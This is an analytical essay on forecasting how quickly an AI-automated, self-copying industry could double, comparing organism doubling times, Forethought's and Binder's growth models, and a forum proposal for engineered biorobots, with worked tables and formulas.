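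Changing how quickly the industry speeds up changes the date a great deal:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time until a doubling takes 5.7 days | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 262,000-fold |
| 5 | 9.8 years | about a billionfold |

The steps are a simplification. If each doubling were instead about a fifth shorter than the one before, the middle case would take 4.8 years.

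The choice of organism matters much less. The next table keeps the middle case but stops the speed-up once doublings reach a given length:

| Shortest doubling time allowed | Time to grow 262,000-fold | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.9 years | 6.0 years |
| Fruit fly, 1.2 days | 5.9 years | 6.0 years |
| One week | 5.9 years | 6.1 years |
| Brown rat, 6.5 weeks | 6.4 years | 7.9 years |
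| Three months | 7.5 years | 10.5 years |
| One year (no speed-up) | 18 years | 30 years |

If growth stops accelerating at the rat's doubling time instead of the fly's, the 262,000-fold expansion takes only about half a year longer, and the full billionfold expansion takes nearly two years longer. The slow doublings at the start take most of the time, with the first six taking four and a half years in total.

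The starting speed therefore matters far more than the choice between a fly and a rat. If the first doublings take two years instead of one, as the "few years" in Forethought's appendix would allow, the industry needs six years for three doublings before it reaches the model's starting pace. The share of output reinvested matters as much. One author conceded in an online discussion that the analysis assumes industry puts all its output into growth. If people kept consuming four-fifths of it, each doubling would take five times as long, and the middle case would need about 30 years instead of six.

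In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might set. They now call their last stage, nanotechnology, "atomically precise manufacturing". A week is about six times as long as the fly's calculated doubling time and about a sixth of the rat's. In the model, a limit of one week adds less than two months to the billionfold expansion, so on this forecast it would change little about when industry gets large, though it would matter more to a rival a few months behind.

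Binder, too, later compared his estimate of annual doubling with living things. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about which organisms replicate fastest and what forecasters can learn from them.

### Whether superintelligence would steepen the curve

The forecast's experience curves come from industries that people run. Forethought posted the note to the forum LessWrong in June 2025, where one reader argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would learn faster because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice. On this argument, costs should halve after fewer doublings of production.

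One of the note's authors replied that better learning would bring a one-time gain without changing how fast costs fall with each doubling of the number of robots made. For example, if human engineers would reach one-month doublings at 100 billion robots, a superintelligence that learned ten times as much from each robot would reach them at 10 billion. After that, each further doubling of the number of robots made would cut costs by the same proportion as it would for human engineers.

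To test this, the reader asked whether ten-year-olds making robots would need to make only ten times as many to match Tesla's price. The author thought they would get stuck, either unable to make a working robot or unable to make a cheap one. Perhaps human engineers would also reach a limit, and a superintelligence would follow the same curve to a higher one.

The author's main objection was that, on a permanently steeper curve, the superintelligence's advantage per robot would keep growing, from tenfold at first to more than a thousandfold, for no clear reason. The reader replied that such ratios already exist, since modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted that the scientific method had brought gains of this kind and that a superintelligence might find something comparable.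 If that gain came gradually rather than all at once, it would look like a steeper curve.

In the worked model the two positions give similar dates. The model's growth rate doubles after every three doublings, so a tenfold gain in learning multiplies the rate by the cube root of ten, or 2.15. If that gain came at the start, the first doubling would take five and a half months, and the 262,000-fold expansion would take 2.7 years instead of 5.9. If the curve instead became permanently steeper, so that the growth rate doubled after every doubling, the expansion would take two years.

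The two cases differ much more in their final speed. After the 262,000-fold expansion, the one-time gain leaves the industry doubling about every two and a half days, within the range that Forethought takes from organisms. The steeper curve leaves it doubling every two minutes, faster than any known bacterium. A forecaster who expects a steeper curve therefore needs a reliable estimate of the top speed even more than Davidson and Hadshar do.

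## Does an organism set a speed limit for machines?

Davidson and Hadshar described their figure of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could double, but an organism's doubling time cannot establish such a bound. If a fly population doubles in two days, the shortest possible doubling time is two days or less. Proving that nothing can double faster would require an argument that covers every possible design. Kempes's account of ribosomes is an argument for a speed limit, but it covers only things that build their parts with ribosomes.

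Forecasters of industry also need a system that can do more than multiply. Write T(any) for the shortest possible doubling time of any physical system, and T(able) for the shortest among systems that can make everything an economy needs. Able systems are a subset of all systems, so

T(any) ≤ T(able)

The fly shows that T(any) is at most two days, but it doesn't limit T(able), because nobody has shown that flies, or anything that breeds like them, could run an economy. Only people with their industry have done that. China's industrial output doubles in about 12 years at its present pace, so T(able) is at most about 12 years. Known cases therefore allow T(able) to be anywhere from less than two days to about 12 years, and a forecaster has to narrow that range by other means.

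### The exchange over "upper bound"

Readers on LessWrong raised part of this problem with Forethought's note. One of them, apparently named Thomas, wrote that he had expected to see "lower bound" instead, and asked why evolution should have found the shortest possible doubling time. He compared the claim to treating a cheetah's speed or a blue whale's size as the most a robot could reach. Since some organisms already double in days, he argued, a superintelligence could probably design something faster.

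Davidson answered that the fly's figure was not clearly a lower bound on speed either, because flies may lack the strength, and especially the mental ability, to rebuild an economy. But he agreed that engineers might do far better than evolution, and said he had been wrong to write "upper bound". He now called the figure an estimate of the top speed that could be too high or too low.

When another reader asked what kind of superintelligence Davidson and Thomas had in mind, Davidson explained that he meant the speed robots might reach after a long period of experiment, not with a design that an AI system got right at the first attempt. The note assumes plentiful AI thinking at the level of the best people, but no higher. Thomas was imagining much better designers, so the two were partly answering different questions.

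In the six-year expansion that follows from Forethought's middle case, a top speed faster than a fly's would save almost no time, but growth that never exceeded one doubling a year would take three times as long. Forecast dates can therefore be wrong by far more if the organism used for comparison breeds too fast than if it breeds too slowly.

### Why machines might double faster than flies

Natural selection favours traits that leave the most descendants in the conditions an organism meets, which are seldom as clean or as rich in food as a laboratory bottle. Most wild populations are about as large as their surroundings can support. A fly in such a population leaves more descendants by finding scarce food, resisting disease and escaping predators than by maturing a few hours sooner. Factories that people or other machines supply and protect could do without much of the equipment a fly needs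 for these tasks.

Breeding and unlimited food can make animals grow much faster than they do in the wild. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gave the example of farm chickens, which by six weeks are far larger than wild adults. A wild bird could not sustain such rapid growth because it gets only slightly more energy from its food than it uses to find it. But his example concerns the weight of one bird. Meat hens start laying at about six months, so a flock multiplies much more slowly than a chick gains weight.

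Thomas's comparisons with the cheetah and the whale also support the view that machines could copy themselves faster than organisms do, up to a point. The British jet car Thrust SSC reached 1,228 km/h in 1997, about twelve times a cheetah's top speed, and the largest container ships carry more than a thousand times a blue whale's weight. Their designers achieved this by giving up nearly everything else that the animals do. A jet car cannot find its own fuel, and a ship cannot build another ship. Engineers have not yet matched any organism at copying itself from raw materials, which is the ability in question here. This is only weak evidence that they can't, since they have had little reason to try while people were available to run the factories.

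Nobody knows whether a machine would have to give up abilities to copy itself faster. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an online essay, describes how such trade-offs appear as a technology matures. In a young field, designs are far from the best possible, so engineers can improve one quality without losing much of another. Later they have to choose between qualities. Computer chips, the essay's main example, started many factors of ten away from the point where such trade-offs begin and improved steadily for decades. Self-copying industry would be a young field, so its first designers might improve speed and versatility together.

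Organisms have had more than three billion years to use up the available gains in growth rate. A search for faster-growing mutants of *Vibrio natriegens* found none, which is consistent with this bacterium already growing nearly as fast as its design allows. If so, a much faster replicator would need a different design.

### Why machines might double more slowly

Organisms that can do more tend to breed more slowly. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, put this to Shulman as an objection. By his rough figures, cyanobacteria double in less than a day, simple plants in a couple of days, insects in perhaps a week and mice in a couple of months. Human populations grow by about 4% a year when people are really trying, so they take nearly 18 years to double. Wiblin wondered whether an economy that makes things as complicated as computer chips, out of so many kinds of material, might also take years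 to double.

Shulman accepted that the trend is real but gave two reasons why it might not carry over to machines. The first was food, as with the chickens, and the second was learning. A person acquires adult skills through years of education and exploration with a single human-sized brain, and every new person has to start again. Developers train an AI system on many thousands of chips at once and then copy the result onto as many more as they like, so new machines would not have to learn from scratch.

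Comparing people with farm animals helps show how much of our slow reproduction is due to body size. A sow can weigh three times as much as a person and has her first litter at about a year old. Suppose she then raises ten piglets every six months, half of them female, and none die. The Euler–Lotka equation gives a doubling time of about four months, compared with 14 years for people with four surviving daughters per woman. An animal at least as heavy as a person can therefore multiply about 40 times faster than people do. Long childhoods and small families account for most of the difference, which supports Shulman's reply.

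His reply does not address Wiblin's point about the variety of materials. A pig builds its whole body from feed that already contains most of the compounds it needs, but a chip factory depends on very pure chemicals and specialised machines from many other firms, whose plants must all double too. Copying the software that runs these plants would save the time needed to train staff, but not to build the plants.

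Shulman also mentioned a trade-off that machines would share. An animal that uses calories to run a brain and learn more has fewer left for offspring. Similarly, a robot that can do many jobs needs more sensors, joints and computing power than one that does a single job, and an industry has to make all of these for each new robot. Specialised machines take fewer resources to copy, but the industry needs more kinds of them.

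### The choice of organisms

The fastest bacteria double in ten minutes, while human populations take about 14 years at their fastest, more than 700,000 times as long. The world population's last doubling took 48 years, which raises the factor to 2.5 million. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which cases to use for comparison the reference-class problem, and here the choice can produce almost any answer.

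Forecasters who agree on the organisms can still get very different results if they average the doubling times differently. The next table uses doubling times of 20 minutes for *E. coli*, 1.7 days for fruit flies, 46 days for brown rats and 14 years for people.

| Way of averaging the four | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the doubling times | 3.5 years |
| Average their logarithms (the geometric mean) | 9 days |
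| Average the growth rates | 80 minutes |

Humans dominate the average of the doubling times, while bacteria dominate the average of the growth rates. The geometric mean treats "ten times faster" and "ten times slower" as equally large differences, so it is the most sensible choice for figures this far apart. But it still depends on which organisms are on the list. Adding duckweed, which doubles in 29 hours, and cyanobacteria, which double in two, lowers the mean to about three days, even though the economy's work is no easier.

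Forethought leaves out bacteria because they are too simple to build complex machines. That is a reasonable test, but it makes people the best comparison, since only humans have built an industry. Davidson and Hadshar use flies and rats and leave people out. The geometric mean of the fly and the rat is again about nine days, which agrees with "days or weeks" largely because of that choice. A forecaster who used people alone would make the opposite mistake and expect industry to take at least 14 years to double, even though China's already doubles in 12 and still depends on human workers.

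### Building a better prior

A sounder prior would weight a range of organisms by how much of an economy's work each could do. The forecaster would then adjust the result for engineering evidence. The example below uses invented weights, with some weight on bacteria for industrial chemistry, some on flies and rats for simple physical work, and most on people.

| Organism | Doubling time | Equal weights | Weighted by work |
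|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 25% | 5% |
| Fruit fly | 1.7 days | 25% | 5% |
| Brown rat | 46 days | 25% | 10% |
| Human | 14 years | 25% | 80% |
| **Geometric mean** | | **9 days** | **3 years** |

Weighting by work moves the central estimate from nine days to three years. This estimate depends heavily on Shulman's point about childhood. If a human-sized body with a copied mind could double as fast as a pig, the human doubling time would drop from 14 years to four months and the weighted average would drop to eight weeks, changing the prior about twentyfold. Forecasters who rely on flies should therefore explain which jobs in the economy something like a fly could do, and those who rely on people should explain how much of human slowness machines would share.

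Engineering evidence comes in at the last step. Because the doubling times differ by such large factors, it is easiest to work with their logarithms. Let m₀ be the logarithm of the prior's central estimate and s₀ its spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms). Let m₁ and s₁ be the same quantities for the engineering estimate. If both follow bell curves on this scale, the updated estimate is

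m = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

The narrower an estimate's spread, the more weight it gets. Suppose a detailed study of factories, mines and power plants found that the fastest achievable doubling time was six months, give or take a factor of three. The two versions of the weighted prior would then change as follows.

| Human entry | Prior estimate | Spread of the prior | Estimate after the study |
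|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 3 years | 29-fold either way | 7 months |
| 4 months | 8 weeks | 8-fold either way | 5 months |

The priors start twentyfold apart and end within a factor of about one and a half of each other. Organisms are such weak evidence about industry that one moderately good engineering study would outweigh them. The bell curve is a simplification, since most of the weight is on a single species, but a study this precise would also outweigh priors with other reasonable shapes.

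The study in the example is imaginary. Binder's and Forethought's estimates of about a year are real, but both start from present production methods, so they are evidence about how fast a self-copying industry would grow at first. Estimating its top speed would require evidence about the steps no later design could skip, such as collecting the energy for each new copy, and how far engineers could shorten them.

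Shulman's own approach is fairly close to this. When Wiblin remarked that a lily pad might not be a perfect model for an economy of silicon and metal, Shulman turned to the prices of chips and robots and the energy needed to make solar panels, rather than defending the comparison.

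## From a fast-breeding organism to a controllable worker

A population of flies that doubles in two days produces only more flies. To run an economy, an engineered successor would also have to make other things, take instructions and do heavy work, and someone would first have to design it and fix its faults. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, made the most explicit proposal for doing all this under Forethought's note and in other discussions on the forum. Readers there, including Davidson and David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, raised objections.

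### Flies that merge into biorobots

Nesov calls his idea macroscopic biotech. AI systems would write the DNA of a small, fast-breeding animal, which he calls a "fruit fly" although it would only resemble one. Laboratories would make the first few with scarce equipment, and the animals would then multiply on cheap feed. Once there were enough, they would merge into biorobots, engineered animals of about 100 kilograms that do physical work on instruction. The process would be something like the metamorphosis that turns a maggot into a fly, and the DNA in every cell would contain the plans for both the small body and the large one. The biorobots would then build ordinary mines, power plants and factories, including ones for computer chips and metal robots.

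Nesov thinks this would be easier than Drexler's nanotechnology because animals already grow quickly from simple feed without a worldwide supply chain. If AI systems did research 100 times faster than people, he expects they could do it in one to two years, which amounts to 100 to 200 years of research at the human pace. The result would be a workforce about as large as humanity. He claims only that engineers could build such a system, not that anyone will, and compares it to a city-sized cheesecake, which is also feasible.

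### Fifty doublings

His example starts with 1,000 flies of one milligram each, or one gram in total. It ends with 10 billion biorobots of 100 kilograms, which together weigh a billion tonnes, roughly as much as all people and cattle. That is an increase of 10¹⁵ times, and

number of doublings = log₂(10¹⁵) = 15 / 0.301 = 49.8

At two days per doubling, the growth takes 100 days, as Nesov says. Two days is a fair figure for flies with all the food they want, since fruit flies in laboratory bottles double in about 1.7. The total changes in proportion to the doubling time:

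| Doubling time | Time to grow from a gram to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1.2 days (calculated for ideal conditions) | 60 days |
| 1.7 days (measured in bottles) | 85 days |
| 2 days (Nesov's example) | 100 days |
| 3 days (slow end of Nesov's range) | 149 days |

The size of the starting stock hardly matters. Starting with ten flies instead of a thousand would add less than two weeks.

### Feeding a billion tonnes of flies

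The calculation leaves out the food the flies would need. They would weigh about a tonne after 40 days and about a million tonnes after 80, with the last doubling adding about half a million tonnes in two days.

The world's farmers harvest about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, or 16 million tonnes every two days. Flies are roughly 70% water, so half a billion tonnes of them contain about 150 million tonnes of dry matter. Even if the flies turned all their food into body mass, they would need nine times the cereals harvested in two days. Real animals turn only part of their food into body mass. If the flies needed about two kilograms of dry feed for each kilogram they gained, as farm chickens do, the last doubling would use a billion tonnes, or a third of a year's cereals.

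On the same assumption, the flies would be eating feed as fast as farmers could harvest it by around day 86, when they weighed about 9 million tonnes. After that they could grow only as fast as farmers supplied the feed. The remaining 990 million tonnes would need about 2 billion tonnes of feed, or eight months of harvests, so the expansion would take about 11 months instead of 100 days. Even that estimate assumes that people eat none of the grain and that the flies need no food just to stay alive.

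Making feed from air and electricity would replace the shortage of feed with a shortage of power stations. The energy stored in the flies added over the last two days would alone require about 20 trillion watts, at least as much as humanity's total power use today.

This slows Nesov's proposal but does not defeat it. Eleven months would still be far quicker than Forethought's middle case, in which robots take nearly six years to reach 10 billion. Farmers could also store feed in advance or use other kinds. One critic pointed out that rice fields leave about a billion tonnes of straw a year, which would cost about $165 billion at $165 a tonne. But fruit flies cannot live on straw, because it is mostly cellulose and other tough plant material. Engineers would have to process it first or give the animals something like the gut microbes that let cattle digest grass.

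The critic mentioned straw to argue that if raw biomass is so plentiful, the doubling time doesn't matter, and the hard part is getting a single biorobot that works. Nesov answered that the flies are machinery, not raw material, because only living cells with the right DNA can make more such cells, and large animals cannot do so every two days. He is right, since straw cannot turn itself into a worker. But the critic's point also stands, because fast growth is of no use until the design works.

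### Making something other than flies

Living cells already make many things besides copies of themselves. Their ribosomes build whatever protein the genetic instructions describe. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares ribosomes to a universal factory assembly line and notes that nearly identical ones work in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines. Drug companies have sold human insulin made by engineered *E. coli* since 1982. Proteins can also assemble other materials.

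Making products slows growth, though, just as consumption slows an industry that could reinvest its output. A population that would double in two days takes four if half its capacity goes into products, and 20 if nine-tenths does. At 20 days per doubling, Nesov's 50 doublings would take 2.7 years. Biotechnology firms often avoid much of this loss by letting bacteria multiply first and then adding a chemical that switches production on. Forethought suggests that small machines might similarly have instincts to stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start building more complex machines.

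Proteins and DNA also break down in heat, so no organism can do the work of a steel furnace. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out this limit and added that a living thing has to carry its whole factory with it. An excavator doesn't need to drill and refine its own fuel, so more of its weight can go into digging.

Nesov's plan avoids the heat problem because the biorobots would build steelworks with their limbs, as people do. But the industry's growth would then depend on how fast steelworks, mines and power plants can double, however quickly the workers multiply. The flies were meant to avoid this constraint.

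### Taking instructions

Forethought itself raised the difficulty of control, in a footnote to its description of fruit flies as a proof of concept. A computer chip runs any program translated into its machine code, but there is no "fruit-fly-readable code", so nobody can program a fly's brain to carry out an arbitrary task. Davidson later made the same argument against Nesov. Human workers adapt to what the economy needs, and Davidson doubted that designers could encode all of that behaviour in DNA, or that flies could learn to take instructions from an AI.

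Nesov replied that nobody would need to control the flies, which would only have to eat and breed. The finished biorobots would do the work, and they would not have to think, because AI systems running on specialised AI hardware could control them remotely. Another reader suggested that even the small animals could carry microwave antennae, so that a central AI could direct each one.

Experimenters have already steered flies by simpler means. In a 2025 PNAS paper on "fly microbots", Sasha Rayshubskiy and his team at the Rowland Institute at Harvard report that they altered the genes of fruit flies and guided them with visual patterns and smells, using reflexes that flies already have. Swarms of flies walked set routes, traced words on the floor and hauled objects nearly as heavy as themselves.

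This is good evidence that people can direct where a fly goes, but much weaker evidence that they can direct an animal to do a job, because flies already walk towards smells and do not already fit valves. Flies are also weak workers. At one milligram each, about a hundred million of them would have to pull together to move 100 kilograms.

To steer a body in detail, an AI would need a way to turn radio signals into precise muscle movements and a design for a nervous system that kept the body balanced. Biologists still understand even small nervous systems poorly. A reader of the AI blog Second Thoughts wrote that researchers have tried for about 25 years, without clear progress, to simulate the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells in a known arrangement. This is evidence that designing a new nervous system to order would be hard, but weaker evidence that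 adapting an existing one would be, since Rayshubskiy's team steered flies without simulating their brains.

Another LessWrong reader asked whether biorobots would raise serious animal welfare concerns. That question would be harder to avoid the more their nervous systems resembled those of real animals.

### Designing the organism

Manheim thought the proposal "a bit silly". He argued that an AI would need a superintelligence's understanding of biology to design an animal for arbitrary tasks, and that by the time such an AI existed, how fast robots can build robots would no longer matter. He also argued that the designers would have to search an exponentially large space of possible organisms for something that may not be possible.

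"Exponential" here means that the number of possible designs multiplies with each part added. A protein is a chain of units of 20 kinds, so a chain of 300 could have any of 20³⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 391 digits and too many for any computer to check one by one. A fruit fly has genes for about 14,000 proteins.

Others draw the opposite lesson from the same fact. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay whose author admits to knowing little physics, gives the large design space as a reason to think that something like Drexler's nanotechnology is possible. The two arguments concern different quantities. If there are *N* possible designs and a share *p* of them work, then

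number of working designs = N × p

average number of blind guesses needed to find one = about 1 / p

A larger *N* makes it more likely that a working design exists, but it doesn't shorten the search. The essay's argument therefore supports Nesov on whether biorobots are possible, but Manheim's argument is about whether anyone could find a working design.

Real designers start from a working organism and change it rather than guessing blindly. Most of its close variants also work, or nearly do, which weakens Manheim's objection. Nesov's main reply was that fast, accurate simulators of chemistry and biology, or specialised AI systems, could do the design work at close to human-level intelligence, given enough computing power and time. Manheim answered that building such simulators would itself take so much biological understanding that they would come after superintelligence rather than before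 it. He granted that the extrapolation was not silly on Nesov's premises, but explained why he rejected them.

Nesov also argued that some of the objections to nanotechnology do not apply because existing life is a proof of concept. Flies show that animal tissue can double in days, and cattle show that it can form large, strong bodies. But no organism does both, and the separate examples do not show that one could, just as the existence of birds and of whales weighing over a hundred tonnes does not show that a hundred-tonne animal could fly.

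Nesov accepts that the first superintelligent systems might be unable to design biorobots on the computers then available. AI developers might first have to build far more computers, which could take years. Davidson granted some chance that industry would skip ordinary robots and go straight to nanotechnology or advanced small-scale biotechnology.

### How far engineers have got with cells

Bioengineers who try to build a living cell from non-living parts face a simpler version of the same problem. The Second Thoughts reader who wrote about worms treats their progress as a test for self-copying robots. Around the end of 2025, the reader wrote that synthetic biology had existed for more than 50 years without producing a synthetic cell that can replicate. The best results the reader knew of were small membrane bubbles that almost divide once, capsules that take in fuel for a chemical reaction,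 and other systems that each do one thing a cell does. This summary comes from a blog reader rather than a specialist, and the reader thought it might be wrong.

It is also true only of cells built from scratch. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States started from a living cell instead. In 2010 they made a bacterium's entire genome chemically and put it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and divided under the control of the new DNA. In 2016 they reduced that genome to 473 genes, smaller than the genome of any natural cell known to grow on its own.

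The team based its first design for the smaller genome on what biologists then knew about the genes, and it did not produce a living cell. They needed three rounds of designing, building and testing to get one that grew, and even then they did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did. The finished cell doubled in about three hours, nine times as long as *E. coli* takes in rich broth.

These results support Nesov's choice to modify existing life instead of starting from nothing. Much work remains, because a fruit fly has about 30 times as many genes as this cell, and its cells have to cooperate as a body.

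### Finding the faults

The critic who mentioned straw thought the real disagreement was about debugging. A programmer can often fix a software fault and have the new version running within hours, but some faults in an engineered organism appear only after weeks or months. The relevant time is therefore how long it takes from starting to assemble a biorobot until it does useful work, rather than how long a fly takes to breed.

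Suppose each round of growing biorobots, watching them work and changing the design takes six weeks. That figure is invented, but it is fairly quick for 100-kilogram bodies. Suppose also that once the design works, the flies multiply to a billion tonnes without running short of feed.

| Rounds of testing | Time spent on testing | Total if flies double in 2 days | Total if flies double in 4 days |
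|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 20 | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 50 | 5.7 years | 6.0 years | 6.3 years |

After 20 rounds of testing, breeding the flies half as fast adds only about a tenth to the total time. AI systems could test many designs at once, which might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still last as long as the bodies take to grow and fail.

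Nesov proposes finding most of the faults in simulation. A fast enough simulator could run through an organism's whole life faster than the animal lives it. He would use laboratory experiments mainly to correct the simulator rather than individual designs, and he thinks a few months of them might be enough.

The critic doubted that a simulator would be accurate for an organism unlike any in its data. He compared it to DGMR, a DeepMind AI system that forecasts rain from radar maps. If its developers trained it only on British weather, he would not expect it to beat ordinary forecasting methods in the United States, even with cleverer engineers. Nesov replied that a biology simulator would have to combine patterns learned from biological data with simulations of the underlying chemistry and physics, which are the same in every organism. He allotted 100 to 200 years' worth of research to making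 this possible.

Nesov is right that physics carries over from one organism to another, but calculating an animal's behaviour from physics takes enormous computing power. Simulators therefore have to rely on shortcuts, and researchers have to check each one against measurements. Perhaps the closest existing example is a University of Illinois simulation of the growth of a near relative of the 473-gene bacterium. The researchers took many of its inputs from laboratory measurements of that bacterium and similar ones. A designer would have no such measurements for an animal that did not exist yet.

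The critic agreed that 200 years of work would improve the simulators, but said they would also have to make a general-purpose biorobot possible sooner and more cheaply than engineers could build ordinary robots. He did not think that humanity without AI was on course to achieve this within 200 years. Another participant put the chance of it above 90%, provided that the human population grew as fast as the population of AI systems and people ignored regulations. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the question. The Venter team's failed first design makes the critic's view seem more likely for the near future, though biologists in 2016 had far weaker computers and AI than Nesov assumes.

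One reader pointed out to Nesov that other organisms would eat and infect the biorobots, and would keep evolving as they did so. Nesov replied that he was starting from animals such as cattle, which manage well enough. But farmers protect their cattle with vaccines and veterinary care, and no two herds are genetically the same. If a billion tonnes of animals shared one design, a virus that could infect one of them could probably infect them all.

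### From small bodies to large ones

Davidson's other doubt was about metamorphosis. As far as he could tell, it means an abrupt change in one organism as it grows, whereas Nesov's proposal requires enormous numbers of separate animals to combine into one, which Davidson called a big jump. On Nesov's figures, each biorobot would need the bodies of 100 million flies.

In a fruit fly's pupa, most of the maggot's tissue breaks down, and small groups of cells set aside in the embryo grow into legs, wings and eyes. All the cells come from one fertilised egg, and each group develops in response to signals from its neighbours. Cells from 100 million animals would first have to establish their positions in the new body. Nesov expects the change to take weeks because metamorphosis takes animals days to weeks, but the heaviest insect larvae weigh a few hundred grams at most, hundreds of times less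 than a biorobot.

Nature offers one modest example of separate organisms merging. When *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba, runs out of food, up to about 100,000 cells crawl together and form a slug a few millimetres long, in which some cells become a stalk and others spores. But the slug is small enough for oxygen to seep in from outside. Animal cells die if they are more than a fraction of a millimetre from a supply of blood or air, so a 100-kilogram body assembled this way would have to build its blood vessels or air tubes before the cells deep inside it suffocated.

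One reader also worried about waste heat. Growth probably produces more of it than merging does. An animal that doubles its weight every two days stores about 28 watts per kilogram in new tissue and may release about as much again as heat. A 100-kilogram animal would then give off nearly 3 kilowatts of heat, about 30 times as much as a resting person. Flies spread out in small containers could get rid of this heat much more easily than one large body, which is an advantage of Nesov's plan to do the growing while the animals are small.

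Davidson thought metamorphosis might not overcome the tendency of larger, more sophisticated organisms to reproduce more slowly. If doubling time rises with the fourth root of body weight, 100-kilogram animals should take about 100 times as long to double their numbers as one-milligram flies, or 200 days instead of two. If biorobots bred like ordinary animals of that size, going from a thousand of them to 10 billion would take 23 doublings, or nearly 13 years. If they doubled every four months, as pigs would in ideal conditions, it would still take almost eight years. Nesov's plan can reach 10 billion in 100 days and a few weeks only if the merging works.

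## Doubling the factories, mines and power supply as well

Workers that multiplied in days would still need mines, steelworks and power stations. Laboratory flies also depend on farms, but a bottle of them uses so little maize that farmers don't have to plant more when the flies double. If flies ate the whole harvest, their population could double only as fast as the farmland did.

The main objection to using organisms as a guide to industry is that the comparison neglects the surrounding ecosystem. An organism doubles by turning part of its surroundings into a copy of itself, whereas an industry that doubles has to double much of its surroundings as well. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this, because they describe many kinds of machine that together copy the whole set. But their fastest doubling time comes from flies and rats whose food supply did not have to grow.

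One way to meet the objection is to include the factories, mines and power supply in the calculation, as Binder does in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts. In the fastest-growing economy he can construct from American data, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction accounts for 19.5%, about four times its present share, and machinery for 17.1%, about sixteen times its present share.

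### Counting what every industry buys

Binder starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. His tables cover 398 American industries in 2017. Companion accounts list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. In his model, machines replace all the workers and industry reinvests everything it makes.

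For an economy with a single industry, the calculation takes one line. Each dollar of output either supplies materials for current production, replaces worn-out plant or becomes new plant, so

1 = materials + replacement + g × plant needed per dollar of yearly output

where g is the growth rate. Suppose materials take 50 cents and replacement takes 5, and the industry needs 60 cents' worth of plant for each dollar it makes in a year. (These numbers are invented.) That leaves 45 cents for new plant, so g is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 a year, and the economy doubles in 11 months. With 398 industries, the same balance has to hold for steel, cement, lathes and everything else at once. The answer is the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann.

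Binder adds the costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as now | Wartime schedules | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Also costlier mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
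| Also delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Also some consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, so before subtracting consumption it would double roughly once a year, close to Forethought's starting estimate. Other rich countries' tables give similar results.

Replacing the workers adds little to the doubling time because machines are cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. If both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's schedules.

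Poorer ore also barely changes the growth rate. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, but metal mining is a very small industry. Electronics makers also need gold and silver, and one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's quantities from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. Binder's calculation covers mines that need up to 20 times as much equipment, and ordinary rock would require far more. Manufacturers would have to recycle these metals or find substitutes.

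Oil is the more serious shortage. Binder estimates that building the industrial plant for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. On wartime schedules and at the costs he projects for 2030, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 17. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is optimistic for present technology.

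### Better methods and building delays

These figures assume that robots would run factories designed for people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops that assumption but considers only methods that manufacturers use now or have used before. Robots need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and the economy could double in nine or ten months without them, even with building delays. Firms would also buy cheaper machines that wore out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a tiny part of the stock for most of its life.

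Binder's model can also use old production methods in 97 industries whose products have changed little enough to compare. Ignoring the cost of labour, American industry could copy itself more than twice as fast in 1947 as it can now. Manufacturers have since replaced workers with expensive machines, which raises output per worker but means that each tonne of steel needs more plant. With nearly free robot labour, the old methods become cheaper. All these changes together give a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Binder considers the gain from removing offices much better established than the others.

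As growth speeds up, delays matter more. If every new machine goes to work only after a fixed lag, the growth rate has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−g × lag)

where a is how much new plant each unit of plant makes in a year. The next table works this out for a lag of three months.

| New plant made per unit of plant each year | Doubling time without the lag | Doubling time with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 10 months |
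| 10 | 25 days | 66 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 27 days |

Making machines a hundred times as productive makes the industry grow just under twelve times as fast. Similarly, doubling the time a fruit fly takes to mature would slow its population growth far more than halving the number of eggs it lays. To make an industry double in days, engineers would therefore have to shorten construction times as well as improve the machines.

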